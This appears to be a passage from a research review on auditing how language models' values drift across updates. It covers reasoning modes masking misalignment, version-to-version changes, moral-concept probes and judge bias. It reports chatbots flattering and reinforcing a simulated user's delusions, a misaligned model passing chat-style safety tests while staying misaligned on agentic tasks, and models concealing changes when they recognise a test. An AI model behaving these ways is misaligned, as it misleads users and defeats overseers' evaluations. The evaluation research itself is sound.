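| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75% harmful data, a model whose answers were 30 points worse with reasoning off would have passed a test with reasoning on. Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the change from 21 points to 5, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished.

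The model did not appear to be hiding misalignment behind aligned answers, since misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training influence the answer again. A ceiling explains part of the effect, because the comparison model already gave aligned answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on, but it can't explain most of a 30-point difference.

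The reasoning setting adds a dimension to the localization grid. If a company tests a model with reasoning on and then switches it off to save money, its users end up in cells the test never covered. The results come from two small models, and most doses had only one training run, so it is unclear whether reasoning hides drift in larger models too.

### Changes between released versions

Outsiders have also compared versions of commercial models, usually without knowing what the developer changed. In an early example summarized by Kaplan, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also reported self-disagreement rates (2.8% and 7.0%), which few such studies do. Naser (2026) tracked changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, neither study reports the smallest change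 it could have detected.

*The Moving Target* comes closer to a calibrated comparison. It audited three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, with three prompt templates for each. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above the level expected without drift, even after leaving out any one benchmark or family. An old benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the next generation. But successive generations differ in data, size and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these caused a change.

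Sometimes a model changes while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a simulated user developed delusions or conspiracy theories. They counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 accessed through OpenAI's API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

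The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and the August data come from an earlier project, SpiralBench. However, ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. An unannounced update is the most plausible cause, but Kirgis and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed.

A single score would also hide two differences in their results. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth of 20 turns and ChatGPT-5 did so most near the end, when a user may need it more. ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, so auditors who test only one of these learn little about how the model treats people who use the other.

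### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's verdicts whether an update changed a concept itself or only the answers that depend on it, so some have looked at activations. Several use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite, such as harm for care.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven models before and after their training as assistants. For each moral foundation, they computed a direction, like a concept activation vector, by averaging the activations for scenarios that involve the foundation and subtracting the average for other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with the foundation lay further along this direction than other posts.

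All five foundations were detectable in all seven models before assistant training, although in the weakest cases the separation was only a little better than chance. Assistant training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers also steered the models with each direction and measured how much their answers to a moral questionnaire shifted. After assistant training, the same steering had about 3.5 times as much effect in the Llama model and 20 times as much in the Mistral model, but only a quarter to a half as much in the Qwen models. How well a direction separates cases roughly corresponds to coverage, and how much steering with it shifts the answers roughly corresponds to weight. On that reading, training can change either one. The paper doesn't draw this parallel, and training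 a raw model as an assistant is a far larger change than a typical update.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, take a less favorable view of the moral structure inside models. They averaged the activations for typical cases of each of the ten concepts, then compared the averages for opposing concepts. In 18 of 23 models, care and harm pointed in broadly the same direction rather than opposite ones. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a model can recognize that a story is about care or harm without clearly representing which of the two it contains.

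A second experiment bears directly on updates. Li and colleagues trained four models with DPO on 251,334 human moral judgments and tracked two things:

- **Accuracy.** How often did the model give the verdict that people gave?
- **Similarity.** If people judge two actions alike, are the model's activations for them alike too? The measure is a correlation over many pairs of actions.

During DPO, the accuracy of the verdicts quickly rose to between 69% and 78%, while the correlation used to measure the internal organization of moral concepts stayed near its starting level of 0.05 to 0.06. A different method, which trained the activations directly, raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the verdicts only slightly. Verdicts can therefore change a great deal while the internal organization of moral concepts, measured this way, stays the same. These results don't establish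 that DPO changed the weight of concepts and not their coverage, because a correlation of 0.05 indicates little organization to begin with, and averaging it over all layers could hide a change in one of them.

If updates mostly reuse what a model already represents, as this suggests, a search for new features will miss much of the change. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends monitoring how existing features shift. Consistent with this, Kassem and colleagues found that bad advice activated a tendency the original model already had.

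Internal readings need a comparison too. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did afterward, yet the model's answers became no less aligned on self-interest. An auditor who saw only the reading could have wrongly concluded that the model had become more self-interested. The training did, however, lower the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to 31 percentage points below the unmodified version's when reasoning was off.

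### Is a stance a value?

A model's verdict can depend on details that have little to do with its values. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how four models judged personal conflicts after small changes to the story. Telling the story from another perspective flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts, and additions that pushed toward one side flipped about a tenth. Someone who reworded the questions between model versions could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in values.

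Giving both versions identical prompts removes this error, and using several wordings shows whether a shift is general. Bhatia and colleagues, who treat a stance as a visible sign of a value, average over 50 questions for the same reason. The average still needs interpretation. WildChat's answers come from a chatbot known for avoiding positions, so a model trained on them may have learned to be noncommittal on any sensitive topic. The map would show this single change in manner as eleven changes in value.

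Questions about separate cases also reveal little about priorities, because a model can approve of both honesty and kindness in every answer without showing which it would give up. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses Q-sorts to study these priorities. In a Q-sort, the respondent arranges statements from most to least agreement, with a limited number of places at each level, so one statement can rise only if another falls. Comparing the arrangements of two versions of a model would measure the weight each gives to different values more directly than comparing their verdicts.

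A model's description of itself is even weaker evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) made versions of GPT-4.1 harmful through fine-tuning and then trained them to be safe again. Some of the smaller versions rated themselves as much less harmful after the second training, but their observed behaviour improved less. A developer who wants to claim that a value changed should therefore look for the same shift in the model's verdicts, rankings and behaviour on tasks, though verdicts are enough for warning users about different answers.

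### Concepts missing from the list

A grid built around deception can't show that a model now treats consent differently. Kaplan originally planned eight dimensions but used only three in the main experiments, and the preliminary run had too few prompts per dimension to rule out smaller changes in the others.

A longer list of concepts helps and reduces statistical power less than one might expect. With ten concepts of twelve cells each, the Bonferroni limit falls from 0.42% to 0.04%. In the invented example, a cell with four flips back would then need 23 flips in the other direction instead of 19. Writing and running 12,000 prompts is the greater burden.

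The two-question design can also indicate that a concept is missing from the list. If a verdict flips on a case to which neither version applies any listed concept, neither coverage nor weight can explain the flip. One such flip may be chance, but a cell with many of them probably involves an unlisted concept. The developer can read those cases or pass them to a method for open-ended discovery. This check works only if the prompts happen to include cases that the missing concept affects.

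### Blind spots in the judge

Most of these studies use one language model to judge another. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be more capable than the models it compares, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after the update. This does not hold for a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spot.

This answers the worry that a judge is too harsh or too lenient by a fixed amount well, but other errors don't cancel. A judge that misses some harmful answers makes every increase look smaller than it is. In the same study, the judge of medical answers recognized only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. It labeled 54% of Qwen's answers as harmful when Qwen had undergone fully harmful training and reasoning was off. If it missed the same proportion there, the true figure was about 70%.

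A judge's scores can also show a change that didn't happen. Suppose the judge tends to rate longer answers as more honest, and an update makes answers longer. The honesty score will rise even if honesty stays the same. The null test can't reveal this, because two rounds of answers from the same model have the same style. One safeguard is to have people judge a sample of answers from both versions, without knowing which version wrote which, and check whether the judge makes the same errors on both. The problem hardly arises in the invented example, because both versions answer with a single word.

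### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Kaplan had two judges rate how much each question looked like a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. But among the self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests showed the same amount of drift as the others. The model's output mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of prompts, when the conversation began with 100 examples of harmful advice, and its behaviour did not change in that condition.

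These checks make it unlikely that test recognition produced the main results, but they are less reassuring for models whose safety training resembles the test. As Kaplan recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then did well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. That model would have passed a grid of questions and answers, so the cells should include tasks as well as questions.

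Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with, because a model can hide a change whenever it recognizes a test. Kaplan names two defences, drawing prompts unpredictably from real use and reading the model's activations, but the experiments did not test either against a model that was trying to hide a change.
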